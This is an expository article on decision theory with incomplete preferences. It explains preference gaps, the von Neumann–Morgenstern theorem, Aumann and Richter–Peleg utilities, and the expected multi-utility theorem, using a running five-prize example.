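# Incomplete preferences: representation theorems and rules for choosing

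## Preference gaps, indifference and the standard theory of expected utility

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. Its central tool is the utility function, which assigns a number to each option so that the agent prefers options with higher numbers. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so an agent with a utility function always prefers one of two options or regards them as equally good. Real agents often have incomplete preferences. For example, a patient comparing a treatment that promises more years of life with one that promises healthier years may neither prefer one nor regard them as equally good. Economists and philosophers have long asked how much of utility theory still applies to such agents.

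### Indifference and gaps

The theory starts from a single relation, "at least as good as", with the symbol ≿. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains, logicians usually take this relation as basic and define the others from it. Suppose that ≿ is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z). Mathematicians call such a relation a preorder. Any two options x and y then fall into exactly one of four cases:

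- x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not. The agent strictly prefers x to y, or x ≻ y.
- y ≿ x holds and x ≿ y does not. The agent strictly prefers y to x.
- Both hold. The agent is indifferent between x and y, or x ∼ y.
- Neither holds. There is a preference gap between x and y.

Completeness is the axiom that, of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It rules out preference gaps but allows indifference and strict preference in either direction.

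In everyday speech a person in either of the last two cases might well report having "no preference". The difference comes out when somebody improves one of the options slightly, a change that decision theorists call a sweetening. Let x and y be indifferent, and let x⁺ be a sweetened x, so that x⁺ ≻ x. Then:

1. x⁺ ≿ x and x ≿ y, so x⁺ ≿ y by transitivity.
2. If y ≿ x⁺ held too, then x ≿ y ≿ x⁺ would give x ≿ x⁺, which contradicts x⁺ ≻ x. So x⁺ ≻ y.

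Any improvement to one of two tied options, however small, therefore breaks the tie. This argument doesn't apply to a gap, because its first line requires x ≿ y, which is false when there is a gap. Improving x may make it better than y, or the gap may persist.

A small example, used throughout, has a preference gap that persists. An agent judges five prizes by two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, which could represent two standards that the agent cares about but has no settled way of trading off. One prize is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both functions.

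| Prize | u₁ | u₂ | Strictly better than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | none |
| B | 1 | 4 | none |
| C | 2 | 2 | none |
| A⁺ | 4.5 | 1.5 | A |
| B⁺ | 1.5 | 4.5 | B |

A is higher than B on the first score (4 against 1) and lower on the second (1 against 4), so neither is at least as good as the other and the two are in a gap. A⁺ is higher than A on both scores, so A⁺ ≻ A. But A⁺ is still higher than B only on the first score and lower on the second (1.5 against 4), so sweetening A has not made it better than B. If A and B were indifferent, A⁺ would be better than B. Of the ten pairs among the five prizes, only two have a ranking (A⁺ over A and B⁺ over B), and the other eight are gaps.

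Gaps have a size in this example. If both of A's scores rise by the same amount t, the improved prize scores 4 + t and 1 + t, and it overtakes B once t reaches 3. For smaller t, the gap remains. So a sweetening that produces a preference does not prove that there was indifference before, since it may have been large enough to close a gap.

Gaps are also not transitive. B is in a gap with both A and A⁺, yet A⁺ is better than A. Indifference in a preorder is transitive, so a theorist can sort options into classes of equals and give each class a number, which can't be done with options in a gap.

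The sweetening test depends on transitivity, and people's preferences are not always transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with a single grain more than the cup before. A drinker who likes coffee unsweetened cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and may call them equally good, but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Somewhere along the row is the first cup that the drinker can tell from the unsweetened one. The drinker prefers the unsweetened cup to this one, but is indifferent between the cup just before it and either of the two. The indifference therefore survives an improvement, from the sweeter cup to the unsweetened one, because the drinker cannot taste such small differences. A lack of preference that persists after an improvement points to a gap only if the agent's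 weak preference is transitive. Philosophers use the same test in the small-improvement argument, from which some of them infer that two options can also compare in a further way, called parity.

### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A ranking of prizes gives their order but does not show whether the second-best prize is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern obtained that information from preferences over gambles. Their theorem is the standard that theories of incomplete preference depart from. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a version of it for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

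Take a finite set of prizes. A lottery p gives each prize x a probability p(x), where no probability is negative and all of them add up to 1. A mixture αp + (1 − α)q of two lotteries is the lottery that results from playing p with probability α and q otherwise. If p gives three prizes the chances (0.7, 0.3, 0) and q gives them (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), then the mixture with α = 0.6 gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The agent now has preferences over lotteries, and a prize counts as the lottery that yields it for certain. The theorem needs four axioms:

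- **Completeness.** For any lotteries p and q, p ≿ q or q ≿ p.
- **Transitivity.** If p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- **Strong independence.** For any p, q and r, and any α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r.
- **Continuity.** If p ≻ q ≻ r, there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.

The idea behind independence is that the two mixtures differ only if the agent gets to play p or q. In the other event both give r, so r should have no bearing on which is better. This reasoning applies when the mixtures are chances. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that few people's tastes satisfy independence when the mixtures are literal ones of coffee, milk and sugar, which the drinker gets all at once. People sometimes violate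 it even for chances, most famously in the Allais paradox, so its defenders offer it mainly as a standard of rationality.

Continuity rules out prizes that are infinitely good or bad relative to the rest. If p is better than q and q is better than r, then p with a small enough risk of r is still better than q, and r with a small enough chance of p is still worse than q. Theorists use several versions of this axiom, which are equivalent for complete preferences that satisfy independence but not for preferences with gaps.

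The theorem is then as follows. A preference satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the prizes such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≿ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

Each sum is an expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that another function v represents the same preference exactly when v(x) = a·u(x) + b for some constants a > 0 and b. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale, but ratios between differences in utility are the same for every such function.

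The proof uses completeness more than once, and a theory with gaps has to do something else at each of those steps. The first step is to pick a best prize and a worst prize, which always exist in a finite set with a complete ranking. The five prizes of the example do not include a best one. Nothing is better than A⁺, B⁺ or C, but none of the three is at least as good as all the rest.

To measure utility, set the utility of the best prize at 1 and of the worst at 0, and take some prize x strictly between them. Consider lotteries that give the best prize with probability α and the worst otherwise. As α rises, these lotteries get steadily better, from worse than x to better than x. By continuity, there is no last α at which the lottery is worse than x and no first α at which it is better, so there must be an α in between at which neither is strictly better. By completeness, the agent is then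 indifferent between the two. Because the lotteries keep improving with α, there is only one such α, and it is the utility of x. In Li's example, an agent ranks Paris above Rome and Rome above a remote village. If the agent finds Rome exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of Paris and a 30 per cent chance of the village, Rome has utility 0.7. Without completeness, there may be a whole range of probabilities at which the lottery and Rome are in a preference gap, and then no single number is the utility of Rome.

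The last step replaces each prize in a lottery with its equivalent mixture of the best and worst prizes, which independence permits. Every lottery is therefore exactly as good as a mixture that gives the best prize with a probability equal to the lottery's expected utility, so comparing two lotteries means comparing two probabilities.

The independence axiom can also depend on completeness, though less visibly. Li splits the axiom into two clauses, that mixing preserves strict preference and that mixing preserves indifference, and recovers the "exactly when" form by going through the cases p ≻ q, q ≻ p and p ∼ q. For an agent with gaps there is a fourth case, which neither clause covers, so p and q could be in a gap while their mixtures with r are ranked. The "exactly when" form forbids this, and McCarthy and colleagues use that form for incomplete preferences.

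No proof of the theorem can avoid the completeness axiom, because the theorem's condition implies it. If a single function u satisfies that condition, then for any two lotteries one expected utility is at least as large as the other, so the preference is complete. Anyone who gives up completeness has to weaken the link between preference and expected utility or use more than one function.

The example extends to lotteries if each lottery gets an expected value on each of the two scores. An even chance of A or B has an expected value of 2.5 on both scores, which makes it strictly better than C, although C is in a gap with A and with B. The preference satisfies strong independence because mixing two lotteries with a third multiplies the difference between them on each score by α, the positive probability of getting the original lottery, and so does not change its sign. The preference is also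 transitive, so an agent can have widespread preference gaps and still satisfy both conditions.

### Doubts about completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern were never strongly committed to the truth of the completeness axiom. They ask the reader to accept "for the moment" an individual whose preferences are complete, in a passage quoted in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017). Much later in their book, they call it "very dubious" whether it is "appropriate or even convenient" to treat the postulate as valid. McCarthy and colleagues cite that remark and add that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already envisaged a utility made up of several numbers but did not develop the idea. The pairs of scores in the example are utilities of that kind.

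Robert Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, made the stronger complaint. Aumann thought that all the axioms describe people inaccurately, but that only completeness is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a requirement of rationality. Some comparisons are so hypothetical that the agent will never face them and can give no honest answer, others are too complex for intuition, and an agent may be willing to make only rough judgements. Aumann imagines somebody who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, prefers the lottery when the odds are reversed, and declines to name the break-even point, which the measuring step in the theorem requires. Two utility scales together can represent these preferences. Both put tea at 1 and coffee at 0, but one puts cocoa at 0.3 and the other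 at 0.7. There is then a preference gap between cocoa and the lottery whenever the chance of tea is strictly between 0.3 and 0.7.

*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes Aumann's complaint, 64 years later, to argue against the completeness axiom. The complaint also gets stronger as theorists include more in the description of a prize. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) applies the four axioms to prizes that include what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. Completeness then requires the agent to compare every pair of lotteries over these combinations of actual and counterfactual outcomes. Such comparisons are surely among the hypothetical ones that Aumann had in mind.

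As evidence that people's actual preferences have gaps, Cailloux and Destercke cite an experiment in which Tversky and colleagues asked about two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Of 104 people who simply chose between them, 48 per cent took the full clean-up. Another 170 people instead supplied a missing figure that would make the two programmes equally good, and judging by their answers, only 12 per cent favoured the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke count something as a preference only if it stays the same when irrelevant features of the situation change, and on that definition many of these people had no preference between the programmes. The result is weaker evidence for gaps on other definitions, because the percentages alone don't rule out the possibility that each way of asking produces its own complete ranking.

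According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require completeness, because it constrains the judgements an agent has and does not oblige the agent to have one on every question. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that the gaps can be filled without violating transitivity or any other condition that rationality does impose. The agent in the example meets this requirement, because ranking all five prizes by the sum of their two scores fills the gaps and keeps both rankings the agent already had.

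The standard argument for transitivity gives less support to completeness. An agent who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap around the cycle, and can be made to keep paying forever. An agent with a preference gap between two stamps prefers neither, so it would not pay to swap them. An agent who trades A⁺ for B, and later B for A, does end up worse off than at the start, but this harm comes from how the agent chooses when its preferences don't rank the options, and a more careful rule might prevent it.

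Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. On that definition completeness follows almost automatically, since a person who has to take either A or B will take one of them. Most of the philosophical literature instead treats a preference as a comparative evaluation. On that view, an agent who is forced to choose and takes A may prefer it, may be indifferent, or may have a preference gap and have picked A because they had to pick something.

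## Aumann's utility function for incomplete preferences

An agent with gaps can't have a utility function that matches its preferences exactly, but it may have one that never contradicts them. Aumann looked for a single utility function u on the prizes that meets two conditions for all lotteries p and q:

- If p ≻ q, the expected utility of p is higher than that of q.
- If p ∼ q, the two expected utilities are equal.

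Economists now call such a function an Aumann utility. Unlike a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, it lets us infer how expected utilities compare from the agent's preferences, but not the reverse. If p has a higher expected utility than q, the agent may prefer p or may find the two incomparable. If their expected utilities are equal, the agent may be indifferent between them or may find them incomparable.

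In the example with five prizes, every weighted sum of the two scores is an Aumann utility, provided that both weights are positive. Two lotteries are indifferent only if they tie on both scores, and then their weighted sums are equal. A strictly better lottery is at least as high on both scores and higher on one, so its sum is higher. Here are two of these functions:

| Prize | Equal weights | Weights of 2 to 1 |
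|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| A⁺ | 6 | 10.5 |
| B⁺ | 6 | 7.5 |

Both functions put A⁺ above A and B⁺ above B, as the agent does. They also rank the eight pairs that the agent leaves unranked, but differently. With equal weights, A and B are tied and both are above C. With weights of 2 to 1, A is well above B, and B is tied with C. The agent's preferences don't favour either function, and someone who saw only the numbers couldn't tell which rankings are the agent's.

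Neither weight can be zero. A one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B has expected scores of 2 and 3, so it is strictly better than C, which has scores of 2 and 2. Using u₁ alone would give both options a score of 2 and so would not represent this strict preference.

### The axioms and the finite case

Aumann assumed that preferences are reflexive and transitive and satisfy strong independence. The remaining axiom is a weak continuity condition, which Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, writes out in this form:

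- **Aumann's continuity condition.** If z ≻ y, then for any x there is some α strictly between 0 and 1 at which αx + (1 − α)y is not strictly better than z.

Aumann's condition says that if z is better than y, then some mixture of y with a positive chance of x is not better than z. The standard continuity axiom requires the mixture to be worse than z when the chance of x is small enough, whereas Aumann's condition also allows the two to be incomparable.

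The condition excludes agents who give one score absolute priority. Suppose an agent compares options by the first score and looks at the second only to break ties. Let y score (0, 0), z score (0, 1) and x score (1, 0). Then z ≻ y, but the agent prefers any lottery between x and y to z, however small the chance of x. Pascal's wager has this structure if the slightest chance of salvation is better than every worldly prize. Herzberg handles such cases by applying Aumann's theorem to the ordinary prizes only. Utility then becomes a list of numbers, with an additional number for each infinitely better prize, and the agent compares these lists in order of priority.

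As McCarthy and colleagues report, Aumann also considered mixture continuity and thought it too strong for the purpose. Mixture continuity requires that if αx + (1 − α)y ≻ z for every positive α, then y ≿ z. Aumann's condition requires only that z is not strictly better than y. A cautious agent who prefers one option to another only if it is higher on both scores violates mixture continuity but satisfies Aumann's condition. Let x score (2, 5), y score (1, 5) and z score (1, 4). Any positive chance α of x, with y otherwise, scores (1 + α, 5) and is better than z. But y only ties with z on the first score, so there is a gap between y and z. The sum of the scores is an Aumann utility for this agent. Weak conditions also have the advantage of leaving room for gaps, which some combinations of stronger continuity conditions rule out for any agent with strict preferences.

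With finitely many prizes, Aumann's axioms guarantee that at least one Aumann utility exists. The argument treats each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of the prizes. If p ≻ q, the direction from q to p is an improvement. Independence implies that a step in that direction is an improvement wherever it starts and however long it is, and transitivity implies that two improvements in a row make another improvement. The improving directions therefore form a convex cone. An Aumann utility is a linear function that increases along every direction in the cone and has the same value at indifferent lotteries.

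In a finite number of dimensions, this can fail only if a sequence of improving directions converges to the exact reverse of an improving direction. A linear function would then have to rise along every direction in the sequence but fall in the limiting direction, which is impossible. Aumann's continuity condition rules this case out.

### Infinitely many prizes

When there are infinitely many prizes, the same axioms do not guarantee an Aumann utility. Aumann gave a counterexample, and Kannai's *Existence of a utility in infinite dimensional partially ordered spaces* (1963) gives one in a space of countable dimension, the smallest infinite dimension. Lotteries that each involve finitely many prizes from a countable list form such a space. Kannai also gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a utility to exist in various linear spaces.

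The weakness of the continuity condition is part of the problem. McCarthy and colleagues prove that in countable dimension every preorder that satisfies strong independence and mixture continuity has an Aumann utility. In uncountable dimension even much stronger assumptions don't guarantee one. One of their examples amounts to an uncountable list of prizes, arranged like the ordinal numbers, in which each prize is better than all later ones. The agent considers p at least as good as q when, for every position on the list, p gives at least as high a chance of a prize at or before that position. A set of utility functions describes this preference completely, but it has no Aumann utility. Such a function would have to fall from each prize to the next, leaving an interval between their utilities. These intervals wouldn't overlap, and each would contain a rational number, which is impossible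 because there are uncountably many intervals and only countably many rational numbers.

Many infinite sets of prizes are much better behaved, for example all sums of money from nothing to a million dollars. This set is compact, which roughly means that it has no missing end points and that finitely many prizes can approximate all the others to any given accuracy. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that on a compact set of prizes a preference satisfying independence and a suitable continuity axiom has a multi-utility representation. That is a set U of utility functions such that p ≿ q exactly when every function in U gives p at least as high an expected value as q. A version of their paper under a pseudonym, Manolo (2002), turns this set into one Aumann utility:

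1. Add a constant to each function in U so that none takes negative values. This changes no comparison.
2. Choose a countable list v₁, v₂, … of functions from U that comes arbitrarily close to every function in U. Such a list exists because the functions are continuous and the set of prizes is compact. If every function on the list agrees that p is at least as good as q, so does every function in U.
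3. Divide each vₙ by its largest value plus one, and multiply it by 2⁻ⁿ. The nth function now never exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, so the infinite sum w of all these functions is finite and continuous.
4. If p ∼ q, every term gives the two lotteries the same expected value, and so does w. If p ≻ q, no term favours q and at least one favours p, so w gives p the higher expected value.

This extends the example's weighted sum to infinitely many scores. The weights must shrink to keep the sum finite, but none is zero, so no strict preference is lost. The choice of weights is as arbitrary as before, and so are the rankings that w adds. Manolo concludes that Aumann was too pessimistic about infinite sets of prizes, because Aumann's counterexample is not a space of lotteries and a slightly stronger continuity axiom is enough on compact sets. That axiom requires that if pₙ ≿ qₙ for every n in two converging sequences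 of lotteries, their limits are ranked the same way.

### Maximising an Aumann utility

An agent can still use an Aumann utility to choose. If p has the highest expected utility on a menu, then p is maximal, meaning that nothing on the menu is strictly preferred to it, because any strictly preferred option would have a higher expected utility. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, notes that Aumann considered this the main merit of the approach, and that the result depends only on the condition for strict preference. Among the five prizes, equal weights select A⁺ and B⁺, and weights of 2 to 1 select only A⁺.

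Evren also explains why a single Aumann utility wasn't enough for economists. Indecision can make an agent's choices look random or intransitive, and it can leave a market with many possible equilibria. To study these effects, economists need to know every option the agent might choose, and one function identifies only some of them. Even trying every Aumann utility can miss some. On the menu of A, B and C, for example, the prize C is maximal. But with weights a and b, C scores at least as high as A only if b is at least 2a, and at least as high as B only if a is at least 2b. No positive weights meet both conditions. An even chance of A or B is strictly better than C, so every Aumann utility has to put at least one of A and B above C.

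If that lottery is also on the menu, C is no longer maximal and the difficulty disappears. Aumann's Theorem B included the claim that this holds generally. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2021) states the claim as follows: if a menu contains all the mixtures of some finite set of lotteries, every maximal lottery on it maximises the expectation of some Aumann utility.

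The claim is false under Aumann's original axioms. Consider an agent who judges options by three scores and strictly prefers a change only if it raises all three scores or raises the second score alone. This preference satisfies all of Aumann's axioms. Let x score (0, 0, 0) and y score (1, 1, 0). Moving from x to y, or to any mixture of the two, raises only the first two scores, so x is maximal on the menu of x, y and their mixtures. Any Aumann utility must give the second score a positive weight, because the agent prefers a rise in that score alone. It can't give the first score a negative weight, because a large rise in the first score with tiny rises in the others would then lower utility, although the agent prefers it. Every Aumann utility is therefore higher at y than at x.

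In a 1964 correction, Aumann showed that Theorem B is true if a finite number of linear functions define the preference, as the two scores do in the five-prize example. It is also true if either of two stronger axioms replaces the continuity condition. One of these, mixture continuity, excludes the agent with three scores. Any lottery that gives a positive chance of an option scoring (1, 1, 1), and y otherwise, is better than x, so mixture continuity would require y ≿ x, which is false for this agent. Theorem C needed a corresponding correction. The Econometric Society's *Online Comments* page describes a one-page note, *Another corrigendum to utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2019), as correcting "a minor error".

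### Richter–Peleg utility

The same idea works for options that are not lotteries. A Richter–Peleg utility, named after Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg, is any function that gives a higher number to the strictly preferred of two options and equal numbers to two options that are indifferent. It doesn't have to be an average over prizes, so there are many more Richter–Peleg utilities than Aumann utilities. For example, A⁺, B⁺ and C could all have utility 1 and A and B utility 0, which would make C one of the best of the five prizes. No Aumann utility can do this.

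In an August 2026 version of their paper, Gorno and Monteiro give necessary and sufficient conditions for a Richter–Peleg utility to exist, even for relations that are not transitive. The first condition is that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. Every preorder meets it. The coffee drinker's preferences do not, because the drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups but has a strict preference between the first and the last. A utility would have to give neighbouring cups equal numbers, so it would give the first and last cups the same number too. If the set of options is countable, this condition is also sufficient.

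Larger sets must also meet a second requirement, which generalises Gérard Debreu's 1954 condition for complete preferences. Debreu required a countable set of options with a member between any two strictly ranked options, or level with one of them, as the rational numbers provide for the real line. When preferences are incomplete, there may be no option in the required position, so Gorno and Monteiro use groups of options instead, none of which contains a strictly ranked pair. For every x ≻ y, there must be a group such that x is at least as good as some member and y is not strictly better than any member. Countably many groups must be enough to cover every such pair, though imaginary options may be added to the set to achieve this. The utility is again a sum with shrinking weights. An option gets 2⁻ⁿ if it is at least as good as some member of the nth group, and another 2⁻ⁿ if it is strictly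 better than some member. In the example, the single group of A and B is enough, and it gives A⁺ and B⁺ a utility of 1, A and B a utility of ½, and C a utility of zero.

If the utility can be any function at all, maximising and maximality can also be made to agree on any given menu. Gorno and Monteiro prove that if a preorder has a Richter–Peleg utility, then for each menu it has one whose highest-scoring options are exactly the maximal ones. But the function has to change with the menu. Both options are maximal on the menu {A⁺, B}, and likewise on {A, B}. A single function for both menus would have to give all three prizes the same utility, which no Richter–Peleg utility can do, because A⁺ ≻ A.

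Some preorders that matter in ethics have no Richter–Peleg utility. One example compares infinite streams of welfare, which have one number between 0 and 1 for each generation. In this preorder, one stream is at least as good as another if, after finitely many generations trade places, it gives every generation at least as much. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that if a numerical measure of social welfare rises whenever some generation gains and none loses, it cannot also stay the same whenever finitely many generations trade places. Gorno and Monteiro show that a measure meeting both conditions would be precisely a Richter–Peleg utility for this preorder. Complete rankings of the streams can meet both conditions, as Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980, but no utility function represents any ranking that does.

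## Representing a preference by a set of utility functions

An Aumann utility never contradicts an agent's preferences, but we cannot recover the preferences from it. A set of utility functions can preserve all the preferences, as the two scores do in the example with five prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had hinted at this kind of utility, and Aumann wrote in 1962 that it was not clear how to work out the idea. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok worked it out four decades later. In the draft signed Manolo, they describe their aim as making the old suggestion precise.

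### The expected multi-utility theorem

The theorem, published in 2004, applies to any compact metric space of prizes, such as the sums of money from nothing to a million dollars. The lotteries are all the probability distributions over these prizes, including continuous ones. A sequence of lotteries pₙ converges to p if the expected value of every continuous function of the prizes converges. The agent's preference is a preorder that satisfies two axioms:

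- **Independence.** If p ≿ q, then αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r for any r and any α strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Closed graph.** If pₙ converges to p, qₙ converges to q, and pₙ ≿ qₙ for every n, then p ≿ q.

Write E_p(u) for the expected value of u under the lottery p. A preorder satisfies both axioms if and only if it has a multi-utility representation by a closed and convex set U of continuous functions, so that for all lotteries p and q,

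p ≿ q exactly when E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

There is a gap between p and q when p has the higher expected value under one function in U and q has the higher expected value under another. In the example, U can be the set of all weighted averages of u₁ and u₂, including u₁ and u₂ themselves.

Every preference with such a representation satisfies the axioms. Independence holds for the same reason as with the two scores, and a weak inequality between expected values can't reverse in the limit. Finding U from the preference alone is the difficult part.

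U can be very large. For sums of money, it could contain every continuous function that never decreases. Then p is at least as good as q only if, for each amount, p gives at least as high a chance of winning that amount or more. Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. It suits an agent who is sure that more money is better but has no settled attitude to risk. Manolo also characterises the preferences over money that satisfy the two axioms and respect strict stochastic dominance. In the sets that represent these preferences, no function decreases, and for any two amounts at least one function gives the larger a higher value.

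### How the proof works

The proof treats each ranking as a change from one lottery to another and uses the geometry of these changes. Its first two steps come from an unpublished 1998 paper by Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells.

The first step is to show that a common part of two mixtures cancels. Suppose that an even chance of p or r is at least as good as an even chance of q or r. Mixing both lotteries with a one-third chance of p preserves the ranking, and so does mixing both with a one-third chance of q. Together these give

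⅔p + ⅓r ≿ ⅓p + ⅓q + ⅓r ≿ ⅔q + ⅓r.

The share of p and q has risen from a half to two-thirds. Repeating the argument raises it to four-fifths, then eight-ninths, and so on towards one. The closed-graph axiom then gives p ≿ q. The one-way independence and closed-graph axioms therefore imply strong independence.

The second step is to collect the improvements into a convex cone, as in the argument for Aumann's finite case. An improvement here is any positive multiple of a difference p − q with p ≿ q, including differences between indifferent lotteries. Because common parts cancel, p ≿ q exactly when p − q belongs to the cone.

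The third and hardest step shows that this cone is closed, meaning that if a sequence of improvements converges, its limit is also an improvement. The closed-graph axiom doesn't give this immediately, because it concerns pairs of lotteries, while a member of the cone is a difference between lotteries multiplied by some number, and these numbers might grow without limit along the sequence. To prevent this, the proof removes the overlap between the two lotteries in each difference, leaving a multiple of rₙ − wₙ, where rₙ and wₙ have no probability in common. The multiple then measures the total probability that moves, and a standard theorem implies that this total stays bounded if the sequence converges. Since the prizes form a compact space, the multiples, the rₙ and the wₙ all converge along some subsequence, and the closed-graph axiom applies to the limits. A theorem of Mark Krein and Vitold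 Šmulian extends the conclusion from sequences to every kind of limit that the last step requires.

Finally, suppose that p is not at least as good as q. Then p − q is outside a closed convex cone, so a separating hyperplane gives a linear function of probabilities that is never negative on the cone but is negative at p − q. If this function is continuous, it is the expectation of some continuous utility function u. It never gives the better of two ranked lotteries a lower value, but it gives p a lower value than q. Let U be the set of all continuous utility functions whose expectations are never negative on the cone. If p ≿ q, every function in U gives p at least as high an expected value as q. Otherwise, at least one gives p a lower expected value than q.

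For the five prizes, we can draw the cone by plotting the rise in the expected first score horizontally and the rise in the expected second score vertically. The improvements fill the upper right quarter of the plane, including its two edges. The change from A to A⁺ is the point (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the cone. The change from B to A is (3, −3), at the lower right, and the reverse change is (−3, 3), at the upper left. Both are outside the cone, so there is a gap between A and B.

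The horizontal axis separates (3, −3) from the cone, and the matching utility function is u₂, which is positive above the axis and negative below it. A tilted line also separates them if it matches a function such as u₁ + 2u₂, which is never negative on the cone and equals −3 at (3, −3). But (3, −3) and (−3, 3) can't both lie strictly on the same side of a line through the origin. A second function, such as u₁, has to exclude (−3, 3), and this is why one utility function can't represent a gap.

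The drawing leaves out two dimensions. Five probabilities that add up to one can change in four independent ways, and two of these make no difference to either score. For instance, an even chance of A or B⁺ and an even chance of A⁺ or B each have an expected value of 2.75 on both scores, so the agent is indifferent between them.

If the preference is complete, every change or its reverse is in the cone. No change can then raise expected utility under one function in U and lower it under another, so all the non-constant functions in U represent the same complete preference. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is this special case.

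### When two sets represent the same preference

A single von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is unique up to its zero and its unit, but a set of functions leaves more freedom. Given a set U, let ⟨U⟩ be the cone formed by adding all constant functions, then all sums and positive multiples of the result, then all limits. Two sets U and V of bounded continuous functions represent the same preference exactly when ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩. Unlike the existence theorem, this holds on every metric space of prizes, compact or not. McCarthy and colleagues prove an abstract version and note that the cone is the largest set that represents the preference. It contains every utility function that never falls when the agent moves to something at least as good.

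Suppose we add the average of u₁ and u₂ as a third function. It gives A and B 2.5 each, C 2, and A⁺ and B⁺ 3 each. The preference doesn't change. An extra function can't create a ranking, because it only adds a condition, and this one can't remove a ranking, because a lottery that is at least as high as another on both scores is also at least as high on their average. Replacing u₂ with the average does change the preference. A is higher than B on u₁ and level with it on the average, so A would become strictly better than B. The cone that u₁ and the average generate is smaller than the original one, because it doesn't contain u₂.

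The theorem also allows us to rescale each function separately. Multiplying u₁ by ten and leaving u₂ alone doesn't change the agent's preferences, but it can change which option has the higher average score. The preferences therefore don't determine what it means to weight the two scores equally.

Neither score is an Aumann utility. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, shows that under Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's axioms, some representing set always consists entirely of Aumann utilities. One way to see this is to take an Aumann utility w and replace each function u in a representing set with the sequence u + w, u + w/2, u + w/3, .... Every function in the sequence assigns a higher value to whichever option is strictly preferred. If u gives p a lower value than q, so do the later functions in its sequence, so the new set leaves the same pairs unranked.

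In the example, such a set must be infinite. With any finite list of positive weightings, a large enough gain on one score outweighs a loss on the other. With two functions, weighted 1,000 to 1 and 1 to 1,000, a gain of 1 on the first score would outweigh a loss of 0.0005 on the second, but the agent's preference has a gap there.

### The committee reading

People often picture the theorem as describing a committee with one member for each utility function. Any member can veto the claim that p is at least as good as q. If p and q are incomparable, one member vetoes that claim and another vetoes the claim that q is at least as good as p.

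In some applications, each utility function in the set belongs to a different person. Manolo gives the examples of a coalition in a bargaining game, whose members have different aims, and of Pareto dominance, which ranks one outcome above another only if nobody loses and somebody gains. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) gives each individual in a society, and the social planner, a set of utility functions instead of just one. A person reserves judgement between two lotteries when two of their own functions rank the lotteries in opposite orders.

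Other authors interpret the set as describing a single, uncertain person. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) describes the functions as the ones the agent finds plausible as candidates for its own preferences, and the rankings that hold under all of them as the ones it is confident about. The mathematics is the same on both readings. In Truman Bewley's related model, the agent has one utility function and several probability distributions.

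The uniqueness result limits how literally we can take the committee. Adding or removing a member whose utility is the average of two others' leaves the preference unchanged, so the preference doesn't determine how many members there are. It also doesn't determine how their utility scales compare. Suppose the committee chose by maximising the lowest score that any member gives. Among the five prizes it would pick C, whose lowest score is 2. Multiplying u₁ by ten wouldn't change the preference, but the committee would then pick B⁺.

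A veto also only prevents one option from being ranked above another. Both options stay on the menu, and an agent that faces A and B still has to take one of them. Unlike a single Aumann utility, though, the representation always identifies every maximal option, including C on the menu of A, B and C.

### How much continuity is enough

The closed-graph axiom is stronger than mixture continuity, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok did not know whether their theorem needed its full strength when the set of prizes is infinite. Shapley and Baucells had already proved a representation theorem with a weaker continuity axiom, but they also required the cone to be proper. A cone is proper if it contains a change from which a small enough step in any direction within the space the cone spans stays in the cone. In the example, any change that raises both scores qualifies. With finitely many prizes, every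 cone is proper.

Manolo objects that it is hard to see which axiom about preferences would justify properness when there are infinitely many prizes. The functions in Shapley and Baucells's representation also need not be expected utilities. Each assigns a mixture of lotteries the weighted average of the lotteries' values, but it may not be the expectation of any continuous utility function on the prizes.

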